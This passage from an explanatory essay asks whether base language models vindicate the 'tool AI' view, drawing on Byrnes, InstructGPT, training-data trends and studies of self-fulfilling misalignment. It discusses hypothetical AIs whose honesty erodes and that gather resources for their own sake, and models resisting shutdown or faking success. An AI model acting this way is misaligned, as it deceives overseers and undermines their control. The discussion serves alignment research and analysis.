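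Byrnes then describes two possible futures. In the first, which he expects, language models keep relying on imitation and never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone eventually reaches superintelligence with a different kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. In the second, someone gets language models that far by making them consequentialist. He argues that the AI will be ruthless in both cases unless researchers invent a way to prevent it.

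Steven Byrnes's view of current models depends on the studies of reinforcement learning. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he called this training a sprinkling of consequentialism on top of imitation. He cited a finding that the base model, given a thousand tries, usually produces the answer that the trained model gives on its first. Picking one option out of a thousand takes about ten bits, whereas he estimates that pretraining contributes hundreds or thousands. In reinforcement learning, a long attempt at a problem yields only one bit of feedback, success or failure, while in pretraining the model learns something from every token. He admitted that researchers outside the AI companies may not know about the latest methods.

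The ten-bit figure is weaker evidence for safety than for his claim about ability. Scheming AIs are common in fiction, and ten bits is enough to turn a character that appears once in a thousand samples into the usual one. It is far too little to find porby's DevilBot at one setting out of $10^{500}$, which would take about 1,660 bits. The ten-bit figure also comes from single answers, whereas the factor of $10^{99}$ that Zhu and colleagues measured over long tasks is about 330 bits. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 330 bits covers the exact wording of all the model's reasoning, and ten bits covers only whether some attempt gets the right answer. Still, it would be risky to assume that training over long tasks changes a model as little as training on single answers does.

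Readers of Byrnes's post questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are mutually exclusive. People pursue goals and plan ahead, and most are not ruthless. A model that imitated a good scientist closely enough might copy both the scientist's planning and the scientist's conscience. One commenter thought that training for good character, if developers continued it alongside other training, would more likely than not produce AIs that are both effective and decent.

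Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. If millions of language models were sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, would they build new sciences on top of new sciences, as humanity did? He thinks that present-day models could not, and that any that could would have to keep updating their own parameters and have some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they chose ideas by measuring results, that measure would gain influence until little remained of the character learned from human text. Without such a measure, errors would pile up.

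The commenter answered that the models' existing values could help determine what they keep, as people's values do when they learn from experience. Neither side has experimental evidence, and the box requires much more than solving any single open problem. Byrnes's argument is strongest as a warning against extrapolating from today's assistants. Even if they are characters selected from a harmless predictor, this tells us little about systems that learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

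### A character that training reshapes

Post-training may also select a character and then gradually turn it into something else. A commenter on the persona selection post described this possibility using *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development. In that story, developers successfully train a base model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. They then train it heavily on long tasks, which distorts the character. The model's idea of honesty loosens until convenient falsehoods no longer count as lies. The model at first gathers information and resources to help users, but training reinforces this so often that the model eventually does it for its own sake.

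One of the post's authors asked whether these goals belonged to the Assistant or to the network behind it. The commenter said they belonged to the Assistant throughout, but thought the distinction breaks down as reinforcement learning makes the model less like a text predictor. The author suggested that the result might descend from the Assistant but resemble no character in the training documents, just as a bat's wing descends from a forelimb that was not a wing.

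Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide to Claude's behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They think the theory could remain useful or become much less useful. If the commenter is right, the change would not happen at any single stage of training, and each round of reinforcement learning would make the base model a poorer guide to the finished system.

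## Are current base models still trained only to predict human text?

The vindication argument describes a model trained once, on human writing, by prediction alone. GPT-3 roughly fit this description. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe base models that also learn from text other AI systems wrote, including worked solutions and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. But the training objective is still mostly next-token prediction.

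### AI text on the web

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on almost half a million English pages from this archive. In a sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms explain only a small part of the result.

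A training set won't match this sample exactly, because developers remove duplicates and filter pages for quality. The study also didn't separate AI-written articles from chatbot transcripts, and the two probably affect a base model differently. An AI-written product review mainly teaches the model a style. A transcript shows an assistant answering a user, so it makes the model more likely to continue a request with a helpful reply. Both change only the data, and the model still learns to predict what comes next.

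### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers also produce training text themselves, on a much larger scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. The developers' data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for that mix. About 6.5 trillion of these were web documents that a model had rephrased, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. Users of early base models had to write "Q:" and "A:" to get an answer. Training on question-and-answer text makes a model more likely to answer without those labels.

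The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Nearly 17% of the pretraining corpus consists of worked solutions with explicit reasoning, including solutions to 250 million mathematics problems. Other documents are designed to show planning or the weighing of alternatives. The team hoped that a base model familiar with many kinds of reasoning would be better prepared for post-training.

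Most of the solutions in the training documents were not checked. A document that says 2 + 2 = 5, for example, contains one wrong token, but the model still learns something from the tokens around it. Training rewards the model for predicting the solution in the document, whether or not it is correct, so the objective has changed little.

Some of the added text pairs instructions with good responses, as in the data used for instruction tuning. Arcee AI says in its post announcing *Trinity Large* that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. The company therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint from the same run after 10 trillion tokens, trained on no instruction data. Even TrueBase probably didn't learn from human writing alone, because the run used the same sources throughout and changed only their proportions.

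### Mid-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, in which they continue training the model on a smaller body of selected text. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. Developers often still call the result a base model, so a model with that label may have had more than ordinary pretraining.

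*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the contents of a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens. About 58% is synthetic, 6% is instruction data and 8% is reasoning that other models wrote while solving problems. The developers included the instruction and reasoning data partly to prepare the model for post-training.

The developers also tested dialogues containing special markers for the start and end of each speaker's turn. Models trained on them kept producing the markers when asked ordinary test questions. The models' score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49% to 0%, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. The developers removed the markers, but the test shows that a little chat data can easily change what a predictor writes by default.

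Other developers also train base models on records of AI agents at work. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 30-billion-parameter model on up to 500 billion mid-training tokens. Most of the tokens came from natural software data, such as code repositories and proposed changes, but 10% came from over a million agent traces, which record an agent's commands and their results. Pretraining data usually contain almost nothing like these traces.

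For these traces, Singhal and colleagues changed which tokens count towards the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the agent wrote token $t$ and 0 if a tool produced it. Suppose an agent runs a test, the terminal prints an error and the agent edits a file. Training scores the model's predictions of the command and the edit, but not of the error message. The model still gets no reward for fixing the program, but it is now learning to predict what the agent does rather than the whole document.

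The traces improved the results even after extensive instruction tuning. In an early experiment with 100 billion mid-training tokens, the model without mid-training fixed 59.7% of the software bugs in a standard test. Mid-training raised this to 60.5% without traces and 63.5% with them.

According to *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), developers don't rely on reinforcement learning alone for agentic training because it is often inefficient and unstable unless the model already shows basic agentic behaviour.

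The K2 Team mid-trained its largest model on about 1.9 trillion tokens, including agent traces, with the same objective as in pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, the model completed 37.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which can require dozens of turns in a live computer terminal, and it followed instructions about as reliably as comparable post-trained models. This qualifies the earlier point that a base model has no particular tendency to finish a long task, because prediction can teach some of that tendency if the training text includes agents that finish theirs. The model was still far from reliable. It got stuck repeatedly trying to interrupt or close programs in 12.9% of attempts, and post-training raised its success rate to 70.2%.

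### Rewards that enter through the data

Even when a model is trained only to predict text, its developers can favour successful behaviour by choosing which text to keep. For part of Olmo 3's training data, its developers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write out their reasoning on problems whose answers a program could check, and kept only the correct solutions.

Suppose a teacher model solves a certain problem in 20% of attempts. After filtering, every remaining attempt succeeds, and the more common of two correct methods is still the more common. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the teacher's probability of writing solution $y$ to problem $x$, the filtered text has the distribution

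$$q(y \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y' \text{ is correct}]}$$

$\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if a solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The filtered text has the same distribution that reinforcement learning with a penalty would give the teacher as the penalty shrinks towards zero. A new model trained to predict this text therefore imitates a rewarded version of the teacher, although the new model itself receives no reward.

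### Rewards during pretraining

Some researchers have proposed changing the objective. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. It gets a reward only if the prediction matches the real token, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct predictions.

The usual loss favours accurate probabilities, but the all-or-nothing reward favours always guessing the most likely word. In the textbook example, where "all" had a probability of 0.44, a model that sampled its guesses from the accurate probabilities would earn the reward 33% of the time, while one that always guessed "all" would earn it 44% of the time.

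The document is still fixed, so the model can't increase its reward by changing the world. But the model writes the reasoning, and training now selects that reasoning for its effect on a later result. This is a limited form of the consequence-based training that ordinary pretraining lacks.

*RLP* (2025) proposes another reward for reasoning before prediction, which needs no separate program to check answers. According to the paper, next-token prediction remains the dominant pretraining method. A year later, the K2 Team still used next-token prediction in both pretraining and mid-training.

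### When descriptions of AI come true

If the training text determines which character a base model tends to portray, descriptions of AI in that text could help bring about the behaviour they describe. Tice and colleagues call the harmful case self-fulfilling misalignment. The model learns from its training documents that AIs behave badly, so it predicts bad behaviour when told that it is an AI. Unlike a self-fulfilling forecast, this requires no incentive to make a prediction come true.

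Tice and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The results described earlier came from adding invented documents about AI throughout both stages. They also tried adding them only during mid-training, or only in an extra final stage of one billion tokens, half of them from the documents. They then gave every model the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

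The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one of two actions. For the first post-training column, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, much like the prompt for the base models. For the second, the prompt described it as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Documents added | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest and harmless" |
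|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs, mid-training only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Misaligned AIs, final stage only | 74% | 48% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs, mid-training only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AIs, final stage only | 1% | 14% | 9% |

With similar prompts, post-training moved the ordinary model only from 45% to 41%, so most of its apparent improvement to 34% came from the more demanding prompt. Descriptions of well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which mostly lasted through post-training. Adding documents late, during mid-training, changed the base models more than adding them throughout, even though the late versions used about a tenth as many. This matters because developers also add much of their instruction and agent data during mid-training.

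The evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is more mixed. The assistant behaved worse than the ordinary one when documents about misaligned AIs were added late in training, but better when they were spread throughout training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Chance might also explain some of the differences, because they trained only one model for each condition.

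Public-domain fiction rewritten to include friendly AIs, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about how AIs behave in high-stakes situations. However, the more effective documents closely resembled the test scenarios, and the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, which might have weakened the effects further.

### A predictor whose default is an assistant

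A model can remain a pure predictor while its most probable output becomes that of an assistant or agent. Suppose that on the web a bare request gets a direct reply 5% of the time, and that developers add 19 requests with replies for each one on the web. In the combined text, about 95% of requests get a reply. A good predictor trained on the combined text will usually reply to a request, while an older one might have continued with more requests, because each predicts what is likely to follow given its training text.

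These changes mainly affect the vindication argument's second premise, that pretraining has produced base models with general capability. GPT-3 still supports that premise, because OpenAI trained it in 2020, before AI text was common on the web. Recent base models are weaker evidence, because some of their skills may have arisen through reinforcement learning in a teacher model that they then learned to imitate. Their success therefore doesn't show that predicting human text alone would have been enough to produce those skills.

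The changes to the data do little to weaken the third premise, that base models have no goals of their own. The text is still fixed before training, and a model can predict an agent's next command without sharing the agent's goal.

But agent traces may weaken the protection that varied human text provides against a network adopting the aims of those it predicts. In a chess record, a network that adopted White's aim would predict Black badly. In the Nvidia traces, training scores only predictions of the agent's side, so a network that adopted the aim of completing the user's task might lose little accuracy on them. If it pursued that aim everywhere, it would still predict the rest of the training text worse. Rewards during pretraining would affect the third premise more directly, because they train the model on the results of text it has written.

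## Why did companies replace base models with instruction-tuned assistants?

Hardly anyone uses a base model today, but in 2020 OpenAI was selling access to them. Its API, which opened in private beta that June, let other companies' software send text to models from the GPT-3 family and get text back. The models returned text meant to match the pattern of whatever they received, so customers "programmed" them by including a few examples of the task (OpenAI, 2020). Early customers included Reddit and the study service Quizlet. Three years later, chat models accounted for nearly all use of the API. If base models disappeared from the market because they had no goals, their existence is little evidence about the systems people will end up with, but they may have disappeared for more ordinary reasons.

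### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI deployed an early model trained to follow instructions in January 2021. On 27 January 2022, it made improved versions, called InstructGPT, the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained the change by noting that GPT-3 had learned to predict web text rather than to safely do what a user wants. Customers could get GPT-3 to perform a task, but this took carefully engineered prompts.

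In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot built on an instruction-tuned model. OpenAI made its chat models available to developers in March 2023.

### The InstructGPT study

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

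1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those responses. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a score.
3. The model from the first step wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

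The reward model learns from pairs of responses. If a contractor preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward model's score, the loss for that pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A response that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison 73% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the scores reflect a rough consensus among a small group.

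Contractors preferred responses from the tuned model, InstructGPT, even when it had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt with examples of instruction-following to give GPT-3. GPT-3 did better with such a prompt, but contractors still chose InstructGPT 71% of the time.

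The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a comparison of how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to a request in French for a short story. GPT-3 wrote three more writing assignments, much as in the moon-landing example, while InstructGPT began the story.

The test prompts came mostly from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. A more important limitation is that all the prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, rather than from customers' finished products. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of what people wanted when they typed requests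 by hand than of what companies wanted from automated software.

Instruction tuning added less than 2% to the compute used to train GPT-3. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. The demonstration step for the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training the final InstructGPT model took 60.

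There was also a cost in ability, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Reinforcement learning made the models worse at several standard language tests. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict its old pretraining text:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\ln p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much weight training gives to predicting pretraining text. Including this text worked better than a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that they had caused this by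 telling contractors to reward humility.

### How the base models went away

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told customers that it would stop supporting Codex, a family of GPT-3 models further trained on computer code, on 23 March. In the email, which a developer posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI explained that Codex had always been a free, limited beta and that the newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding. It said dropping Codex would let it invest more in its latest models.

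One of these models, code-davinci-002, was useful for much more than code. OpenAI's record of retired models, *Deprecations*, lists it as a base model, and janus called it the base model of GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that people were using Codex for all sorts of purposes, and he thought three days' notice of the shutdown would damage developers' trust in OpenAI.

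Researchers objected that they could no longer check published results. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that 96 papers mentioned Codex in their abstracts and noted that nobody can reproduce an experiment without the exact model it used. Developers on the forum also complained that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the suggested replacement, accepted only about half as much text and could not fill in a gap in the middle of a program.

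OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep it available to researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Researchers had to apply for access, and OpenAI decided who qualified. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute interruption on 2 June, so the model was still running then.

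Access to the base version of GPT-4 was narrower from the start. A participant in the online discussion *Impressions from base GPT-4* said that OpenAI granted it "very selectively for research purposes". janus, who had access, was still waiting for permission to share its output. OpenAI's application form for researchers later listed the GPT-4 base model as an option, according to a forum post titled *Researcher Access Grant*.

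In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* added that the company had no plans to publicly release new models for its older text-completion service. OpenAI offered two replacement base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but its *davinci-002* advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. OpenAI later scheduled both replacements to shut down on 28 September 2026, citing declining usage. By November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. If they shut down on schedule, OpenAI had offered base models for more than six years.

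OpenAI partly caused the decline in usage. Microsoft's *Davinci-002* describes the model as used primarily for fine-tuning, or further training on customers' own examples. OpenAI stopped allowing new fine-tuning of it in October 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and OpenAI never put a more recent base model on general sale, so we can't tell how many customers would have paid for an up-to-date one.

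Anthropic and Google did not make this change publicly. Ouyang and colleagues mention work from 2021 and 2022 in which Anthropic researchers proposed language assistants as a way to study alignment, and Anthropic launched Claude as an assistant in March 2023. Anthropic's staff can study its base models, as Marks and colleagues did in the coin-flip test, but customers get the assistant. Google also sells its Gemini models as assistants, but it publishes base versions of its smaller Gemma models, so several of the experiments described earlier could use them.

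### Reasons the companies gave, and reasons people infer

#### Ease of use

OpenAI gave this reason repeatedly, and it is the best supported. The InstructGPT study found that people preferred the tuned model even to a well-prompted base model. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI introduced its chat service for developers, the service accounted for 97% of the API's GPT usage. That figure overstates customers' preference for the chat format, because GPT-4 was available only through chat and the cheapest good model was also a chat model.

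#### Harmful output

OpenAI also said that tuning made its models more truthful and less toxic. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence on toxicity is weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and much more when prompted to be toxic. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

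In 2022, instruction tuning reduced accidental harm but not deliberate harm. OpenAI acknowledged that instruction-following models may be easier to misuse, and said that solving this would require training models to refuse some requests.

Chat models may also have given OpenAI more control over customers. In 2020 the company reviewed each application before launch, and it was especially concerned about misuse of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. One developer in the Codex thread suspected that OpenAI wanted to phase out text completion so that it could add more guardrails, though that motive is an inference. OpenAI did say that the chat format lowers the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to process. The format lets software keep a developer's instructions separate from text that users supply.

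#### Protection against copying

Competition is another possible reason, also inferred. It is a reason not to publish a strong base model's weights (its parameters), because a rival that obtained them could skip the expensive pretraining and make its own assistant. It doesn't explain replacing base models in OpenAI's API, which never gave customers the weights of any model. In 2020, OpenAI listed revenue, the difficulty and expense of running the models, and control over misuse among its reasons for offering an API rather than publishing its models.

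Withholding base models also does little to stop rivals from learning from a model's output. Assistants are good sources of training text, and Olmo 3's developers used worked solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In July 2023 OpenAI was working to add token probabilities to its chat service, although these make a model easier to imitate. Fear of copying may explain why companies keep base weights private, but it does not explain the switch to assistants well.

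#### Cost of serving

OpenAI said that it was retiring the old GPT-3 models partly to make better use of its computing capacity. Its prices show that this was a reason to replace large, old models rather than base models in particular:

| Model | Type | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base | $20 |
| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned | $20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | Chat | $1.50 for input, $2 for output |
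| davinci-002 | Base | $2 |

The original base model and its tuned counterpart cost the same, and OpenAI retired them on the same day. The replacement base model, which Microsoft describes as smaller and faster, cost a tenth as much.

Tuning could still save money indirectly. If customers prefer a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to a base model with 175 billion, a company can serve them with a model less than a hundredth of the size. Users could also save on prompts, because a tuned model might not need examples. At davinci's price, 1,000 tokens of examples would have added two cents to every request. These savings are a plausible commercial motive, but OpenAI did not mention them when it introduced InstructGPT.

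### What researchers can still study

Since companies stopped selling base models, outside researchers have relied mainly on developers who publish weights. The lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Open weights don't always include a base version. In August 2025, OpenAI published only the post-trained version of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Alibaba released base versions of its smaller Qwen3 models but not of the largest. Mistral gave its trillion-parameter Large 4 three weeks of extra training before publishing the weights in October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this training raised the model's scores on coding and cyber defence.

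Several other developers do publish base models. The European Open Source AI Index, which records whether developers release base weights separately from the finished model, includes Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. DeepSeek released a base version of V3.1, and Arcee AI released TrueBase, which was trained without instruction data. On 2 December 2026 the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B, a nine-billion-parameter base model. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the release includes earlier checkpoints, training logs and the data for the main phase of training, with the data for the final phase to follow.

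What researchers can find out depends on how much a developer releases:

| What is available | Example | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant through an API | Claude | The behaviour of the finished system |
| Post-trained weights | gpt-oss | The finished network's internals, with no base model for comparison |
| Base and post-trained weights | Gemma 3 | What post-training changed |
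| Weights, checkpoints and training data | Olmo 3 | When a behaviour appeared, and which documents might have caused it |

Most well-known models don't meet the criteria in the last row. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Without it, outsiders can't check whether a "base" model learned from example dialogues or records of AI agents, so it's hard to tell whether assistant-like behaviour came from predicting human text.

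*Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which drew on interviews with AI researchers, found that access to models also considerably influences their choice of research topics. For the vindication argument, the biggest gap in the evidence concerns the base models behind companies' strongest products. Only the companies can readily test whether these models show signs of goals, and they choose which results to publish.

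### Did customers want agents?

Gwern's argument predicts pressure to remove the person who checks a machine's suggestions and to train systems by trial and error. The replacement of GPT-3 by InstructGPT is poor evidence for the first prediction, because users still typed a request, read one answer and decided what to do with it. GPT-3 had misread their requests, and InstructGPT fixed this without acting on anyone's behalf. By Karnofsky's standard, an assistant used this way is arguably a better tool than a base model, because it tries to answer the user's question.

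The prediction about training has more support. Training GPT-3 on demonstrations uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, and it was enough to produce a model that contractors preferred to a well-prompted GPT-3. OpenAI could have sold that model as an assistant, but it went on to reinforcement learning because contractors liked the results even better. The market therefore rewarded a move away from pure prediction before there was much demand for autonomous systems. But this was a small step towards an agent. Each round of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning consisted of one prompt, one response and one score, so the model got no practice in pursuing an aim through a series of actions.

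If Gwern's reasoning about human reviewers is right, assistants may also have increased the pressure to build agents. If a person with an assistant spends one minute on a prompt instead of ten, but still needs ten minutes to check the answer, checking rises from half of their time to 91%.

Companies gave models the ability to act after instruction tuning, as a separate change. In June 2023, almost a year and a half after InstructGPT became the default, OpenAI introduced function calling, which lets a model request that software run a particular program. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI released a public test version of its Agents API, which can run agents on OpenAI's machines and let them continue a task across many turns. Adding the ability to act fits Gwern's prediction much better than the loss of base models does, because the customer is paying for work that continues without a person approving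 each step.

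## How have the original participants judged the debate since GPT-3?

Several participants in the tool AI debate have since said how they think it turned out, and others have tried to judge it too. They often disagree because they are judging different claims. Someone asking whether capable thought requires goals will look at a base model like GPT-3, while someone asking what people would build will look at the agents that companies now sell. Karnofsky was the first to change his mind, four years before GPT-3.

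### Karnofsky

In 2012 Karnofsky wondered why so few experts supported the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He guessed that they had strong objections they weren't bothering to state, and that the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, gave up this guess. After getting to know AI researchers, he had concluded that no field had the relevant expertise.

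In his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky says that when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researcher criticise it with an argument like his own about tool AI, so he thought it less likely that the distinction mattered. This is weak evidence about the distinction itself, because researchers who had never thought about the subject wouldn't have raised the argument even if it was sound.

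He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results, whereas his tool was supposed to show its reasoning. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still thought tools had some potential, but he now saw a greater risk that they would be infeasible.

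The point about transparency has held up well, since a base model's output reveals none of the calculation behind it. The point about agents has held up less well for base models. GPT-3 became general by predicting text, without acting or earning rewards, so Karnofsky's 2012 view looks better on this question than his 2016 one. But developers did need reinforcement learning to get reliable agents. Karnofsky did not concede in his 2016 revision that thinking requires goals.

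By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and had a large financial stake in it through his wife, a co-founder and the company's president. In an 80,000 Hours interview that month, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he came close to endorsing the vindication argument's third premise. He said that if developers only ever trained AI to predict the next word, there would be "basically no reason" to expect it to acquire power-seeking motives. He had debated this with Soares, who argued roughly that such an AI would either never reach human-level intelligence or have to acquire those motives. Karnofsky said he hadn't understood Soares's reasoning.

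He was less confident about reinforcement learning. Training an AI to succeed at short tasks might teach it to fake signs of success, but gives it little experience of benefiting from deceiving people or accumulating resources. He didn't know how such habits would generalise, and he expected the tasks to get longer. He was moved most by the argument that people will eventually tell an AI to make money by any means and reward it for the result, without checking carefully how it got there. This is close to Gwern's argument about what people will choose to train, and it doesn't require Yudkowsky's claim about what thinking involves.

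Karnofsky also said that one of the leading theories for why models resist being switched off is that they are playing the role of an evil AI, but he thought this problem should be relatively easy to fix. So he saw little danger in a base model's own motives, some in the characters it plays, and more in agents that people might train later.

### Gwern

Gwern thought events had confirmed his view. When a forum user asked in 2021 how Karnofsky's objections looked almost ten years on, Gwern replied that his rebuttal still basically stood, and gave military drones as his first example. People had promised that a human would always authorise an attack, but there were now reports that fully autonomous drones had killed people in Libya. The US Department of Defense had meanwhile settled for principles such as making its systems traceable. These examples support his claim that people will remove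 the human reviewer, but they are weak evidence on whether intelligence brings goals, because a drone is not generally intelligent.

He then made a stronger claim based on GPT-3, that agency was "the default, and difficult to keep from leaking into any system of interesting intelligence". He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which can turn up in systems that nobody designed as computers. In 2016 he had argued mainly that people would build agents because agents would outperform tools, but now he was suggesting that a system could become agent-like without anyone intending it.

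Bostrom had warned that a tool's internal search might settle on a dangerous plan. In a later note, quoted in the discussion West started, Gwern wrote that he had found this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only to predict text. He added that learning by imitation is also a kind of reinforcement learning.

However, GPT-3's imitations of agents don't show that it contains the kind of search Bostrom described. Gwern thinks a system that can portray an agent on request already blurs the line between tool and agent, while janus saw those agents as characters in the text and asked whether the network itself had goals. Both views could be right about GPT-3.

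In 2023 Gwern commented on a 2013 discussion of AI risk between Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and others. As Gwern summarised it, Amodei seemed to think that neural networks wouldn't tend to have particular goals, or that if they did, people could easily align them and confine them to answering questions. He also seemed to expect networks to look things up in databases and reason by transparent logical steps. Gwern said this "tool AI" perspective had not aged well and made Anthropic ironic.

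Another participant asked whether people didn't now have roughly this, since language models had turned out more like oracles than expected. Gwern answered that they were "not even remotely oracle like", because they resembled humans, who need decades of training to act as oracles and still do it badly. He added that even a model's written reasoning was not a transparent procedure, because a model could often reach the right answer after someone had inserted errors into that reasoning. It therefore couldn't simply be following the written steps.

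The other participant explained that they were using "oracle" in Bostrom's sense, to mean an AI that answers questions and doesn't act. Pretrained models seemed to fit, although this was changing quickly as people gave them tools. Gwern was judging all of Amodei's picture, including the databases and transparent logic, and that part clearly failed. The expectation that networks would have no particular goals has been much more accurate as a description of base models.

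Gwern also said that nearly everyone had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. He made an exception for Legg, who in 2008 had come closest to describing a base model with his passive predictor, but thought Legg had been wrong about other important things.

### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky underestimated how far language models would get. Before GPT-4 came out, he suggested that making models bigger might have stopped improving the real quality of their output at about the level of GPT-3. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky has admitted that he was wrong about when neural networks would succeed. But Gwern pointed out that Yudkowsky's main objection had been that nobody could understand these networks well enough to trust them with great power, and their success doesn't answer that objection.

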